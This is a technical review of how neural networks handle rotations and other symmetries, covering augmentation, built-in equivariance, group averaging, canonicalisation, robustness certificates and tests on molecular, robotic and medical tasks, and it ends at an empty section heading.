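A simplified camera records the horizontal and vertical position of each point, $x$ and $y$, but not its depth, $z$. Points at $(x, y, z) = (1, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 5)$ therefore both appear at $(1, 0)$ in the picture. A quarter-turn about the vertical axis moves a point from $(x, y, z)$ to $(z, y, -x)$, so the two points move to $(0, 0, -1)$ and $(5, 0, -1)$ and appear at $(0, 0)$ and $(5, 0)$. The same picture can therefore turn into two different ones, depending on depths that the camera didn't record.

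Let $s$ be an object and $P(s)$ its picture. A rotation $g$ acts on pictures only if $P(gs)$ depends only on $P(s)$ and $g$. Two objects that look alike from the front but differ at the back break this condition, because turning them around gives different pictures. An architecture that takes one photograph as input cannot have built-in equivariance to such rotations, because they do not act on its input. Any robustness to them must come from training, and the tests on objects in unusual poses showed that this robustness can be patchy.

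An invariance guarantee proved for point clouds may not carry over to a robot with one scanner. An invariant network treats a laser scan and a rotated copy of it identically. But a scan taken from one place misses the far side of the object, so if the object turns, the scanner records different points rather than a rotated copy of the first scan. Complete lists of a molecule's atoms and the ModelNet40 point clouds avoid this problem because they include every atom or cover the whole surface of each object.

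### Data in which the pose carries information

Built-in invariance can also be exact and unhelpful. People write digits upright, so an ordinary network can use the pose to tell a 6 from a 9, but a rotation-invariant network can't.

*To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tasks that lack a symmetry from data in which some poses are much more common than others, even though the correct label may be the same at every pose. The data have *distributional symmetry breaking* if $p(gx) \neq p(x)$ for some input $x$ and some transformation $g$, where $p(x)$ is the probability of $x$. For example, photographs of coffee mugs usually show the handle at the side, whereas a baseball can appear in any orientation.

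One way to test whether a dataset favors some orientations is to split it into halves, rotate every item in one half at random, and train a small network to tell the halves apart. The score is the network's accuracy on held-out items. If the data come in all orientations equally often, no network can beat 50%. For upright digits and quarter-turns, the highest possible accuracy is 87.5%, because a quarter of the randomly turned digits land upright and look like the unrotated ones. For rotations in three dimensions, it is 100%.

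Lawrence and colleagues applied the test to standard collections:

| Dataset | Contents | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 86.9% (ceiling 87.5%) |
| QM7b | Small molecules | 89.7% |
| ModelNet40 | Computer-designed objects | 93.9% |
| QM9 | Small molecules | 98.3% |

They also found strong asymmetry in two other datasets. In OC20, which contains molecules on catalyst surfaces, this is probably because every surface lies in the same plane. In rMD17, which contains simulated motions of small molecules, the asymmetry varied widely between molecules. The orientation of a QM9 molecule has no physical meaning and probably comes from the software that generated the coordinates, which can align molecules by default.

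The same test works for other symmetries. One dataset describes crystals as text for language models, which requires listing the atoms in some order. A network distinguished the original order from a shuffled one 95% of the time. This may explain why shuffling the atoms during training had made such a model worse at generating crystals.

The asymmetry matters more for some tasks than for others. The table compares object recognition on ModelNet40 with predicting a molecule's dipole on QM7b. The dipole is an arrow that describes how the molecule's charge is spread. The first two rows both use graph transformers.

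| Network | ModelNet40 accuracy, original poses | ModelNet40 accuracy, random rotations | Dipole error, original poses | Dipole error, random rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 78.1% | 16.9% | 100 | 161 |
| Augmentation | 62.0% | 62.4% | 52 | 53 |
| Built-in equivariance | 60.1% | same | 41 | same |

On objects in their original poses, symmetry lowered accuracy by 16 to 18 points. Augmentation did not avoid this loss, because it removes the information in the pose just as an equivariant architecture does. But the network that kept this information was nearly useless on rotated objects, a failure that can't be seen by testing only on the original poses. For dipoles, symmetry cut the error by at least half, even on the original poses. It also helped, or did little harm, for nearly all the properties tested in QM9. The models were deliberately simple, so the differences between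 rows are more informative than the scores.

Lawrence and colleagues tried to predict the answer from an object's orientation alone. On ModelNet40 this gave 12.5% accuracy, compared with 8.9% after the objects were randomly rotated. On QM9, knowing the orientation reduced the error by only 2% to 5%. In a dataset they constructed with every dipole along the same axis, it reduced the error to about a third, and a network without built-in symmetry beat the equivariant one. Built-in symmetry hurts when the pose predicts the answer, which a high score on the first test doesn't establish.

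This doesn't explain why symmetry helps so much on molecules that all come aligned. One possibility is that small groups of atoms occur in many orientations even when whole molecules don't, so an equivariant network can reuse what it learns about a group in any orientation. When Lawrence and colleagues cut QM9 molecules into local neighbourhoods and repeated the test, the score fell from 98.3% to 65.9%. They don't claim to have shown that these varied local orientations are the cause.

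Their theory explains how symmetry can hurt even if the correct answer is exactly invariant. They study linear regression with $n$ examples and $d$ features, of which $d_0$ are invariant. With many more examples than features, complete augmentation always helps. The expected error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1} \ \text{ without augmentation and } \ \frac{\sigma^2 d_0}{n-d_0-1} \ \text{ with it},$$

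where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the labels. With 100 examples, 50 features and 10 invariant ones, the errors are $1.02\,\sigma^2$ and $0.11\,\sigma^2$. But with more features than examples, as is common in neural networks, augmentation can increase the error. Suppose a pose-dependent feature happens to track an invariant one closely. An unconstrained model can use both as readings of the same quantity, while augmentation scrambles one of them.

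Symmetry can also reduce accuracy if a network is too small. *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity* (2026) studies the final part of a network, which turns internal features into scores. A symmetric network must keep or drop these features in whole blocks. For example, suppose a block has three features, each missing feature adds 1 to the error, and the network has room for only two. An unconstrained network can keep two features and has an error of 1, while a symmetric one must drop all three and has an error of 3. Trained networks broke the symmetry at such sizes and became nearly symmetric at sizes where whole blocks fitted.

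### Changes to individual pixels

Rotation equivariance does not guarantee robustness to an attacker who changes each pixel slightly. Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, nevertheless report that it helps. They built convolutional networks of 4 and 10 layers, added layers equivariant to quarter-turns or changes of scale, and trained them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without adversarial examples. They then attacked the networks with two gradient methods, FGSM and PGD. FGSM changes every pixel once, by at most $\varepsilon$, in the direction that raises the loss. PGD takes repeated smaller steps within the same limit and is the stronger attack.

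On CIFAR-10, a 10-layer network built entirely from quarter-turn layers scored 65.0% under PGD at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 37.8% at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. An ordinary network trained on PGD examples scored 67.0% and 42.1%. Scores this close would be remarkable for a network with no adversarial training.

Built-in equivariance doesn't guarantee robustness to small changes in the input. One theorem shows that an equivariant classifier is equally sensitive to such changes at every pose, but that sensitivity can still be high. Quarter turns give only four versions of an image, so a small change to the pixels almost always produces an image that isn't one of them. The symmetry doesn't constrain how the classifier's output changes in that case.

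Results were also mixed when Wang, Uddin and colleagues attacked pictures that already had natural damage such as fog or blur. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a network with an extra quarter-turn branch averaged 13.6% accuracy, compared with 7.3% for the ordinary network. The version with both rotation and scale branches, which had been the most robust on clean pictures, averaged 3.0%. Gradient attacks can also fail because a network's gradients are uninformative, and other attacks have broken many apparent defences for that reason, so attacks that don't use gradients would be a useful check. Wang, Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small datasets and common attacks.

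Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *You can't have it all*, found a trade-off between stability under rotation and stability under adversarial pixel changes. They trained ordinary convolutional networks and versions with built-in equivariance to quarter-turns on random rotations of up to ±θ, increasing θ in steps from 0° to 180°. As the range grew, the networks' labels became more stable under random rotation but less stable under PGD, an attack that makes small pixel changes to alter the label. On CIFAR-10, the share of labels that survived a PGD attack with $\varepsilon = 2/255$ fell by more than 50% for an ordinary network trained on all rotations. Training against larger pixel changes also made labels less stable under rotation. Both patterns appeared across four datasets.

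Their PGD experiments on colour images used a modest 10 steps. This is less of a problem here than it would be for a claim that the networks were robust, because a weak attack can miss vulnerabilities, but if it already fools a network, a stronger attack will fool it at least as often. The study measured rotation robustness as average stability under random rotations, so it leaves open whether pixel robustness also trades off against worst-case accuracy under rotation.

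Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off in a simplified model, but the proof supports less than they conclude from it. In the model, one coordinate of the input matches the label with probability $p$ and stays in place under rotation. Many other coordinates carry faint traces of the label, and rotation rearranges them. The theorem considers classifiers with an accuracy of at least $1-\eta$ under every pixel attack of a certain size, and concludes that such classifiers do badly under rotation when $p$ is close to ½ and $\eta$ is close to 0. But changing nothing also counts as an attack, so their accuracy on unchanged inputs must be at least $1-\eta$. A step in the proof shows that it is at most $\eta p/(1-p)$. Both can be true only if

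$$\eta \ge 1-p.$$

When $p$ is near ½, $\eta$ can't be close to 0, so no classifier meets the conditions for the conclusion. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate is correct with probability $p$ under every rotation and every such pixel attack, so in this model one classifier can have both kinds of robustness.

The evidence for the trade-off is experimental and doesn't directly contradict the claim of Wang, Uddin and colleagues, who changed the architecture. Kamath and colleagues mainly changed the training data, and saw the same trend with and without built-in equivariance to quarter-turns. A direct test would train both architectures on the same rotations and evaluate them against the strongest available attacks. A rotation guarantee is not a reason to omit a separate defence against pixel changes.

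## Can a guarantee be had without an equivariant architecture?

Running an ordinary network on every transformed copy of an input and averaging the outputs gives it an exact symmetry, as does turning every input to a standard pose first. Like built-in equivariance, both methods work for any weights. A certificate proves only that the answer for one particular picture holds over a range of angles. A test can find failures but can't rule them out. Worst-of-10 training gives no guarantee, and ensembles are exactly symmetric only when averaged over all possible starting weights.

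### Averaging over every copy

*Group averaging* replaces a network $f$ with

$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} f(gx),$$

where $|G|$ is the number of transformations in the group. If the input arrives already transformed by some $h$, the network sees the copies $ghx$ instead of $gx$. As $g$ runs through the whole group, so does $gh$, so the sum has the same terms in a different order. Suppose a network gives the correct label a score of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2 at the four quarter-turns of a picture. The average is 0.7, whichever way up the picture arrives. For forces, the program rotates each prediction back to the original frame before averaging.

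Averaging can also spread a mistake to other poses. If the four scores were 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, the average would be 0.4, and the classifier could be wrong at all four poses instead of three.

Averaging takes one run of the network per transformation, which is modest for a small group. Hänseroth and Dreßler describe a useful case that needs only two runs. Some interatomic potentials have rotations built in but not inversion, which moves every atom to the opposite side of the centre. Inverting a crystal must leave its stress unchanged, but DPA-4-Pro, one such potential, scored 0.04 on their inversion test after scoring 0.99 on their rotation test. The false stress can slowly tilt the simulated crystal out of shape. Averaging the stresses predicted for the crystal and its inverted copy reduces the error to rounding level and doubles the computation.

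A continuous group has infinitely many elements, so the program can average over only some of them. Averaging over eight evenly spaced angles gives invariance to turns of 45°, apart from interpolation error, but not to a turn of 10°. If the program instead draws new random rotations for each input, the result varies from run to run. Averaging over a hundred random rotations reduces the typical variation to a tenth of what it is with one.

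### How many copies are enough?

Finite groups can also be too large to average over. If a task doesn't depend on the signs of 20 input numbers, the average runs over $2^{20}$ sign changes, or about a million. *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry* (Tahmasebi and Weber, 2025) compares how many copies exact and approximate symmetry require. In its setting, a fixed list of transformations, with weights that add up to 1, must work for every function in some family and every input.

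For exact symmetry, the list of transformations must contain the whole group if the family of functions is rich enough. With quarter-turns, for example, the family may include a function that equals 1 at one orientation of a picture and 0 at the other three. Its weighted average, evaluated at the four orientations, gives the four weights. The average is invariant only if the weights are equal, so none can be zero.

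Approximate symmetry here means that averaging reduces the squared asymmetry to at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Writing $\tilde f$ for the averaged function, the requirement is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,g}\,|\tilde f(x) - \tilde f(gx)|^2 \;\le\; \varepsilon\; \mathbb{E}_{x,g}\,|f(x) - f(gx)|^2$$

for every $f$ in the family. Tahmasebi and Weber prove that a random list of

$$n = \frac{2.67\,\big(\ln|G| + \ln(1/\delta) + 0.7\big)}{\varepsilon}$$

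transformations, rounded up, achieves this with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. The number of copies therefore grows with the logarithm of the group's size, whereas exact symmetry needs the full size. That is the sense in which approximate symmetry is exponentially easier.

For the million sign changes, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the formula gives 512 copies. Because $\varepsilon$ applies to squared differences, the typical asymmetry falls only to about a third of its original size ($\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$). Reducing it to a tenth takes about 5,100 copies. For the four quarter-turns, the formula gives 179 copies, although four would give exact symmetry. At these settings, the theorem helps only for groups with about 300 elements or more.

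The proof splits a function into an invariant part and parts that average to zero over the group. Averaging over $n$ random transformations leaves the invariant part unchanged and shrinks the squared size of each other part to about $1/n$ of its original value. The logarithm comes from requiring all the parts to shrink at once.

The theorem's guarantee is an average over inputs, even in the stricter version that holds for every transformation separately and needs four times as many copies. A function can therefore meet the requirement and still be badly asymmetric on a few inputs, which an attacker could look for. Tahmasebi and Weber show that no comparable bound can hold for all inputs and all functions at once. Even for functions that change at a limited rate, a uniform bound can require a number of copies proportional to the size of the group.

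Their experiment also measures an average. They trained a small network on a task that is symmetric under the million sign changes, then averaged its predictions over random subsets of those changes. Most of the reduction in test error came with the first 32 sign changes.

For the classical estimators that Tahmasebi and colleagues study, augmenting the data with a subset of transformations gives exactly the same result as training without augmentation and averaging over that subset afterwards. This doesn't carry over to neural networks, whose output isn't a simple sum of contributions from the training examples. *Sparse Data Augmentation for Optimization with Provable Guarantees* (Tahmasebi and Weber, 2026) shows that, under certain smoothness conditions, training with one fixed random subset of transformations can nearly reach a stationary point of the fully augmented loss, where the slope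 is zero. That guarantee covers only the training, so the trained network can still be asymmetric.

### Turning every input to a standard pose

Canonicalisation needs only one run of the network. A rule picks one member of the input's orbit, and the network processes that member instead. An input and its rotated copy have the same orbit, so the rule picks the same member for both and the network receives identical inputs. The invariance is exact even if the network has never trained on a rotated example. For equivariance, the program rotates the output back to match the input's original orientation.

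For pictures, Gandikota and colleagues use the average direction in which brightness increases within a circle around the centre. This direction rotates with the picture, so the program can turn every picture until the direction points upwards. The table shows their accuracies on CIFAR-10 in percent, with test rotations in steps of 1°. The adversarial training includes a penalty for giving different outputs at different poses.

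| Method | Unrotated | Average rotation | Worst rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.0 | 40.1 | 1.3 |
| Rotation augmentation | 85.5 | 76.0 | 44.7 |
| Adversarial training | 71.3 | 70.3 | 52.3 |
| Standard pose, no augmentation | 88.0 | 84.1 | 68.6 |
| Standard pose and augmentation | 85.4 | 81.8 | 71.1 |

The standard pose raised worst-case accuracy far more than adversarial training did, with very little extra computation.

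The rule is fragile, and so the guarantee is weakest, when a picture's average brightness gradient is close to zero. Suppose the gradient is (0.01, 0). A tiny change to some pixels can make it (−0.01, 0), which flips the standard pose by 180°. Interpolation during a rotation can cause such a flip too. If the gradient is exactly zero, every pose satisfies the rule equally well, and Gandikota and colleagues note that the program needs a second criterion to choose one.

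No rule can remove every jump. To see why, consider drawings of two labelled dots, A and B, around a fixed centre. Suppose a rule gives each drawing a standard pose that is the same for all its rotated copies and changes only gradually as the dots move. Now let B go once around the centre while A stays put, with both dots one unit from the centre. The drawing ends as it began, so its standard pose does too. During this movement, A's position in the standard pose goes around the centre a whole number of times, $m$, which may be zero. B makes one more full turn than A, so its position in the standard pose goes around $m+1$ times.

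Now suppose we repeat the trip with B closer and closer to the centre. Because $m$ is a whole number, it can't change gradually, so it stays the same. When B reaches the centre, carrying it around changes nothing, so the standard position of A doesn't move and $m = 0$. Next, suppose we keep B one unit out and repeat the trip with A closer and closer to the centre. Again, $m$ stays the same. When A reaches the centre, all the drawings along the trip are rotated copies of one another, so the standard position of B doesn't move and $m + 1 = 0$. Since $m$ can't be both $0$ and $-1$, the rule can't exist.

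Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) prove more general results of this kind, including for rotations of point clouds, in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*. The output is still invariant, since all copies of a drawing share one pose, but it may not be smooth. In a molecular simulation, the predicted energy could jump as the atoms drift past a point where the pose switches, and the forces would be undefined there. To avoid this, Dym and colleagues average the network over several candidate poses, with weights that fade to zero before a pose drops out. Shifts don't have this problem, because subtracting the average position of the atoms gives a standard pose that changes gradually.

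The rule for choosing a pose can also be learned. A network scores every pose in the orbit, and the program takes the one with the highest score. Gandikota and colleagues point out that the result is invariant for any weights of the scoring network, because the highest score in an orbit is the same whichever pose the input starts in. The program can score all four poses for quarter-turns, but it has to search over continuous angles, and the guarantee fails if the search stops at different peaks for different starting poses. *Equivariance with Learned Canonicalization Functions* (Kaba, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) uses a small equivariant network to choose the pose and a large ordinary network for the main task.

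### Choosing a crop

A rule can pick the same part of a scene most of the time when the camera moves, even though the shifted pictures don't form an orbit. Shifman and Weiss score every possible crop of a picture using only the pixels inside it, and the network processes only the highest-scoring crop. If the camera moves by a pixel, that crop is usually still in the picture and usually still scores highest. The choice changes if that crop leaves the frame or a newly visible crop scores higher.

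The score doesn't have to locate the object. In one version, Shifman and Weiss scored each crop by multiplying it by a fixed pattern of random numbers, adding up the results and taking the remainder after division by a fixed number. The table gives the results for that version, with no retraining. Stability is the percentage of photographs whose nearest picture stayed the same under every one-pixel shift.

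| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Stability before | Stability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.1 | 82.7 | 62.4 | 94.7 |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3 | 67.8 | 57.0 | 95.2 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 83.5 | 78.1 | 65.6 | 94.5 |

The method lowered DINOv2's accuracy by about 1.5 points and ConvNeXt-Large's by more than 5, probably because the network receives less of the picture and the random score may select a poor part of it. A second version, whose score favours large blobs, raised DINOv2's stability to 95.1% but lowered its accuracy slightly more than the first did.

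The theory guarantees stability for a percentage of pictures but can't guarantee it for each one. If the winning crop is equally likely to be anywhere in the picture, at least 91.0% of pictures keep their crop under the worst one-pixel shift. This lower limit falls to 42.3% for shifts of up to nine pixels, where the measured figure for DINOv2 was 61.5%. With cyclic shifts, no crop leaves the picture, and an adapted version of the method is fully stable for whole-pixel shifts.

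### Certificates for a range of angles

If only a few transformations are allowed, testing the network on all of them can prove that it is robust to them on a given picture. Whole-pixel shifts of up to 6 pixels in each direction make 169 cases, and if the label is right in all of them, no such shift can cause an error on that picture. A range of angles contains infinitely many cases, so a certificate also has to cover the angles between those tested.

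One approach computes the lowest and highest value each pixel can take over a range of rotations, such as 0° to 10°, then carries these limits through the network layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the correct label stays above the highest possible score of every other label, no angle in the range can change the answer.

Separate limits for each pixel are often too loose. Suppose that over the range of angles one pixel brightens steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 while another darkens from 0.8 to 0.2 at the same rate. Their sum is always 1, but the separate limits allow any sum from 0.4 to 1.6, so they include pictures that no rotation produces. If the network would make a mistake at a sum of 1.2, the certificate fails even though every rotated picture is safe. Limits that depend on the angle avoid this. With $s$ running from 0 to 1 over the range, the pixels are $0.2 + 0.6s$ and $0.8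 - 0.6s$, so the $s$ cancels and the sum is exactly 1.

Interpolation makes such limits hard to compute. The value of a rotated pixel is a mix of four original pixels, and both the proportions and the choice of the four change with the angle, so the value follows a curve with kinks. The DeepG system (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) fits straight lines above and below this curve at sampled angles. It then bounds how far the curve could go past the lines between samples and moves the lines by that amount. Splitting the range of angles into smaller pieces makes the lines fit better but requires more computation, and the limits tend to loosen as they pass through more layers.

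Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers. The program turns the picture by many random angles, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation $\sigma$, and returns the label with the most votes. If an attacker first turns the picture by $\alpha$, the total turn follows the same bell curve centred on $\alpha$. The two curves overlap, so a small $\alpha$ can't change the votes much. If the winning label has at least a share $p$ of the votes, it keeps its majority for every turn with

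$$|\alpha| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a bell curve lies. With $\sigma = 20°$ and $p = 0.9$, the limit is $20° \times 1.28 \approx 26°$. The worst case is a label that wins at every angle below 26° and at none above, so its share drops to half when the attacker moves the centre to 26°.

The program has to estimate $p$ by sampling, which typically takes thousands of runs per picture, and the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The certificate also applies to the voting classifier rather than to the original network.

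Interpolation causes trouble here too. The argument holds only if a turn by $\alpha$ followed by a turn by $\beta$ equals a single turn by $\alpha + \beta$, and on a pixel grid the two results differ slightly. TSS, a method that Li, Weber and colleagues published in 2021, instead rotates the picture to each of a fine grid of angles and calculates how much the pixels could differ between any angle in the range and its nearest grid point. Random pixel noise in the voting lets the certificate tolerate differences of that size. On ImageNet, TSS proved that the label stays correct under any rotation of up to 30° for 30.4% of pictures. That figure is five years old, so it doesn't show what certificates can do now.

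For a given network and set of transformations, certified accuracy is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, and a search gives an upper bound. Each certificate covers only one image, so the program has to repeat the whole calculation for every new one, whereas an equivariant architecture needs one proof for all inputs.

### Testing in place of proof

Despite its title, Hänseroth and Dreßler's *Reference-free certification* consists of tests. The rotation test uses a 13-atom cluster and eight random rotations, so it takes nine runs of the model.

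To show what the test adds to an ordinary accuracy score, Hänseroth and Dreßler altered a Lennard-Jones potential, a simple formula for the energy between pairs of atoms, in two ways. One version adds an energy that depends on the atoms' positions along a fixed direction in space. Its average energy error was 0.024 eV per atom, and it scored 0.00 on the rotation test. The other adds a pull towards the cluster's centre. Its error was higher, at 0.089 eV per atom, but it scored 1.00. A potential with a lower energy error can therefore do worse on symmetry, but both potentials are artificial, so they don't show how often this happens in trained models.

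The faulty version also shows why the test needs to check forces. Because the cluster has a regular shape, its energy did not change when it rotated, and only the forces revealed the fault. The same thing happens in a flat example with four atoms at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Let the false energy be the sum of $x^2$ over the atoms, which is 2 at every angle. The force on the atom at (1, 0) is (−2, 0). After a quarter-turn that atom sits at (0, 1), where the force should be (0, −2), but the formula gives (0, 0).

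Eight rotations can easily miss a rare failure. If a model goes wrong at 5% of orientations, the chance that all eight random rotations miss them is

$$0.95^8 \approx 0.66.$$

If a model goes wrong at 1% of orientations, eight random rotations have a 92% chance of missing the fault. Finding a 5% fault with 95% probability takes 59 random rotations, a 1% fault takes 299, and a 0.1% fault takes about 3,000. Hänseroth and Dreßler repeat the test for clusters of ten elements, which helps if the bad orientations differ between clusters. But the test averages the deviations over the eight rotations, so an energy error of 4 meV at one of them adds only 0.5 meV to the average. The test is therefore good at detecting models that are slightly asymmetric everywhere, such as PET, but poor at detecting those with a few bad poses.

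Tests can also find faults that a proof would miss. The M3GNet potential has a strictly local formula, so its predictions should not change when the same crystal is described with a different repeating cell. It scored 0.29 on a test of this, and Hänseroth and Dreßler suspect the fault is in the code that lists each atom's neighbours in skewed cells.

Passing the rotation test does not show that a model is safe to use in simulations. Hänseroth and Dreßler retrained a small MACE model in three ways on 572 calculations for a layered sulphur compound. The version in which all weights could change had the lowest force error on held-out data, 0.055 eV/Å, and passed the rotation test to within rounding error, as its architecture guarantees. But in a simulation of a different sulphur crystal at 300 K with this version, the crystal heated to nearly 2,000 K within 100 steps and the simulation crashed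 at step 140. The original model and the other two versions completed all 10,000 steps.

The rest of the test suite had detected the problem. It has 14 tests, and the faulty version's combined score was 0.04, while the other three models scored between 0.88 and 0.99. Its worst failure was with three atoms, where the energy that depends on all three together should fade as one moves away. The suite takes a median of 24 minutes per model on a single workstation, so developers can run it after each round of retraining.

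## When is a guarantee worth more than a better average?

An augmented network can be more accurate than an equivariant one on most inputs but much worse on a few. The choice between them depends first on how often those few inputs occur.

Take two invented models. The augmented one gets 2% of inputs wrong at ordinary poses and 30% wrong at bad ones. The equivariant one gets 4% wrong at every pose. If a share $p$ of inputs arrives in bad poses, the augmented model's error is

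$$0.02\,(1-p) + 0.30\,p = 0.02 + 0.28\,p,$$

which reaches 4% when $p = 0.02/0.28 \approx 7.1\%$. At $p = 5\%$ the augmented model is still ahead, with an error of 3.4%, but at 20% its error is 7.6%. The break-even share also depends on how bad the bad poses are. If wider augmentation cut the 30% to 10%, the equivariant model would win only above 25%.

This calculation assumes that someone knows $p$, that nothing pushes inputs towards the bad poses, and that one error doesn't affect another. It also doesn't help an engineer who has to show that a failure is impossible.

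### Selection favours the bad poses

If an attacker chooses the pose, every input can arrive in a bad one, so $p = 1$. The augmented model's error is then at least 30%, because the attacker can search for the worst pose of each input separately. For example, the augmented point-cloud classifier lost 20 more points of accuracy to a search than to random rotations.

Selecting the highest-scoring candidates can do the same damage without an attacker, because it favours any candidate whose pose inflates its score. Wang built an agent that trains five predictors and explores where they disagree about an outcome, treating disagreement as a sign that there is something to learn. When Wang rotated a familiar object and the planned action together, the equivariant predictors disagreed exactly as much as before, while disagreement among ordinary predictors rose 6.4-fold. A stretched object, which was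 new, raised the ordinary predictors' disagreement only 1.7-fold. An agent using them would spend much of its time on rotated copies of things it had already explored.

Chemists face a similar problem when a potential has to report how uncertain its forces are. They can use the reported uncertainties to rank atomic configurations and recompute the most doubtful ones with quantum mechanics. The uncertainty of a force has a direction, so it should rotate with the system. Suppose a force is uncertain by 2 units along a nanotube and by 1 unit across it. With the tube along the $x$ axis, and then turned by 45°, the covariance matrix in two dimensions is

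$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A common method predicts only one variance for each axis. It can't represent the covariance of 1.5, so after the rotation it loses the information that the uncertainty lies mostly along the tube.

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Equivariant Evidential Deep Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, built a method that predicts the whole matrix and rotates it correctly. They measured how well each method's uncertainties ranked the actual force errors, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the two orders agree exactly. They then randomly rotated every configuration of a double-walled carbon nanotube and measured again. With the full training set, the correlation changed by 0.006 for the equivariant method, 0.043 for a version without the symmetry, 0.077 for the method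 with one variance per axis, and 0.140 for an ensemble of five networks. The ensemble's change is close to the 0.17 gap between it and the equivariant method on liquid water (0.61 against 0.78), so it is large enough to affect which configurations a chemist recomputes.

The sizes of these changes are somewhat suspect. An exactly equivariant method should show no change, yet this one's correlation moved by 0.047 when it had trained on 30% of the data. An ensemble of equivariant networks shouldn't change either, because neither its errors nor its disagreements depend on orientation. Wang, Cui and colleagues attribute the small changes to numerical precision and details such as how the code selects neighbouring atoms. The study also didn't test a competitor that learned rotation-consistent uncertainty from augmentation, so it shows how much worse a method does when it ignores the symmetry, but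 not how a method that learns the symmetry would compare.

### Poses that nobody planned for

A device can estimate its own path from an accelerometer and a gyroscope, but the sensor may be mounted at any angle. *GINIO* (Kim, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a network for this task that is equivariant to all rotations and tests it on recordings of human motion. A filter, which keeps a running estimate of position and orientation, combined each network's predictions with the raw readings. The table gives the error of the estimated path in metres and the number of arithmetic operations per prediction.

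| Network | Usual orientation | Random rotation | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ResNet) | 1.73 | 35.70 | 39 million |
| Ordinary, augmented | 1.84 | 8.69 | 39 million |
| EqNIO, equivariant about the vertical axis | 1.55 | 76.39 | 207 million |
| GINIO, equivariant to all rotations | 1.62 | 2.02 | 18 million |

Augmentation cut the ordinary network's error under rotation by three quarters, but the remaining error was more than four times GINIO's. EqNIO did best in the usual orientation but worst after a random rotation, because its built-in symmetry doesn't cover tilts. GINIO, which is also equivariant, has a lower average error than EqNIO once about one recording in 1,200 comes from a sensor at an arbitrary angle.

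GINIO's error still rose under rotation, going from 0.95 m to 2.45 m on a second dataset. Since the network itself is exactly equivariant, the rise presumably comes from the filter and the rest of the system. Augmentation didn't help the ordinary network on that dataset. Its error was 2.99 m without augmentation and 3.01 m with it.

Kim and colleagues also remounted a wheeled robot's sensor in two new orientations, each turned 90°. The ordinary network's error was 8.15 m and GINIO's was 0.50 m. Augmentation narrowed the gap, but GINIO without augmentation still had the lower error. In the original mounting, the two networks were about equally accurate.

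Robot manipulation shows a similar pattern, though its symmetry is less exact. *SAVLA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on GR00T N1.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. SAVLA adds a small network that estimates how far the scene has turned and straightens the image, followed by an equivariant component that generates the movements. Li, Li and colleagues tested it in a simulator by turning the whole scene about the vertical axis and measuring the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

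| Model | Turned by up to 30° | Turned by 35° or 45° |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | 41.5 | 1.9 |
| Augmented, by warping the pictures | 69.1 | 24.0 |
| Augmented, by rendering the scene again | 74.5 | 59.2 |
| SAVLA | 90.4 | 64.5 |

Both kinds of augmentation stopped at 30°, so the last column measures extrapolation. The rendered version trained on the same 13 angles that the first column tests and still trailed SAVLA by 16 points, so unfamiliar angles can't explain that gap. Part of it is probably unrelated to rotation, because SAVLA was also about 6 points better than GR00T N1.5 on unturned scenes of this kind.

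SAVLA's movement component is exactly equivariant, but on its own it had a 46.0% success rate on the turned scenes, barely more than the ordinary model. Adding the straightening step to the ordinary model gave 63.5%. Most of SAVLA's remaining failures come from the straightening, which treats the scene as flat even though objects stand up from the tabletop. When Li and colleagues supplied a true picture from the standard viewpoint, SAVLA's success rate rose from 90.4% to 97.3%.

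On a real robot arm, SAVLA succeeded in 80 of 140 attempts across seven angles and the ordinary model in 67, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. Both got much worse as the angle grew. SAVLA's success rate fell from 75% at 0° to 45% at 30° in either direction.

On medical scans, whether a guarantee is worth more than a better average can depend on how far the scan is rotated. Saragih (2026), in *Augmented Equivariant Mesh Networks for Anatomical Segmentation*, trained every model on rotations of up to 27° and tested them at 15° and 40°. In a task that involved marking aneurysms, bulges in the walls of blood vessels in the brain, an ordinary network, DGCNN, scored 88.2 out of 100 for overlap with the correct region on unrotated scans, 87.5 at 15° and 81.8 at 40°. Three equivariant versions scored between 93.6 and 95.8 at every angle. On one set of dental scans, the 40° rotation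 lowered ordinary methods' scores by 28 to 30 points on a stricter overlap measure, even though they had been trained on rotated scans.

Augmentation made the ordinary network almost insensitive to a 15° turn, but not to a 40° turn. A user who expects 40° turns could augment more widely, and the comparison doesn't rule out that this would work. The equivariant networks were also better on unturned aneurysm scans, so the guarantee didn't require giving up average accuracy. On liver surfaces, however, Saragih found that robustness to rotation came with some loss of accuracy in the usual pose, where consistent alignment can carry useful information.

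### Errors that feed back into later inputs

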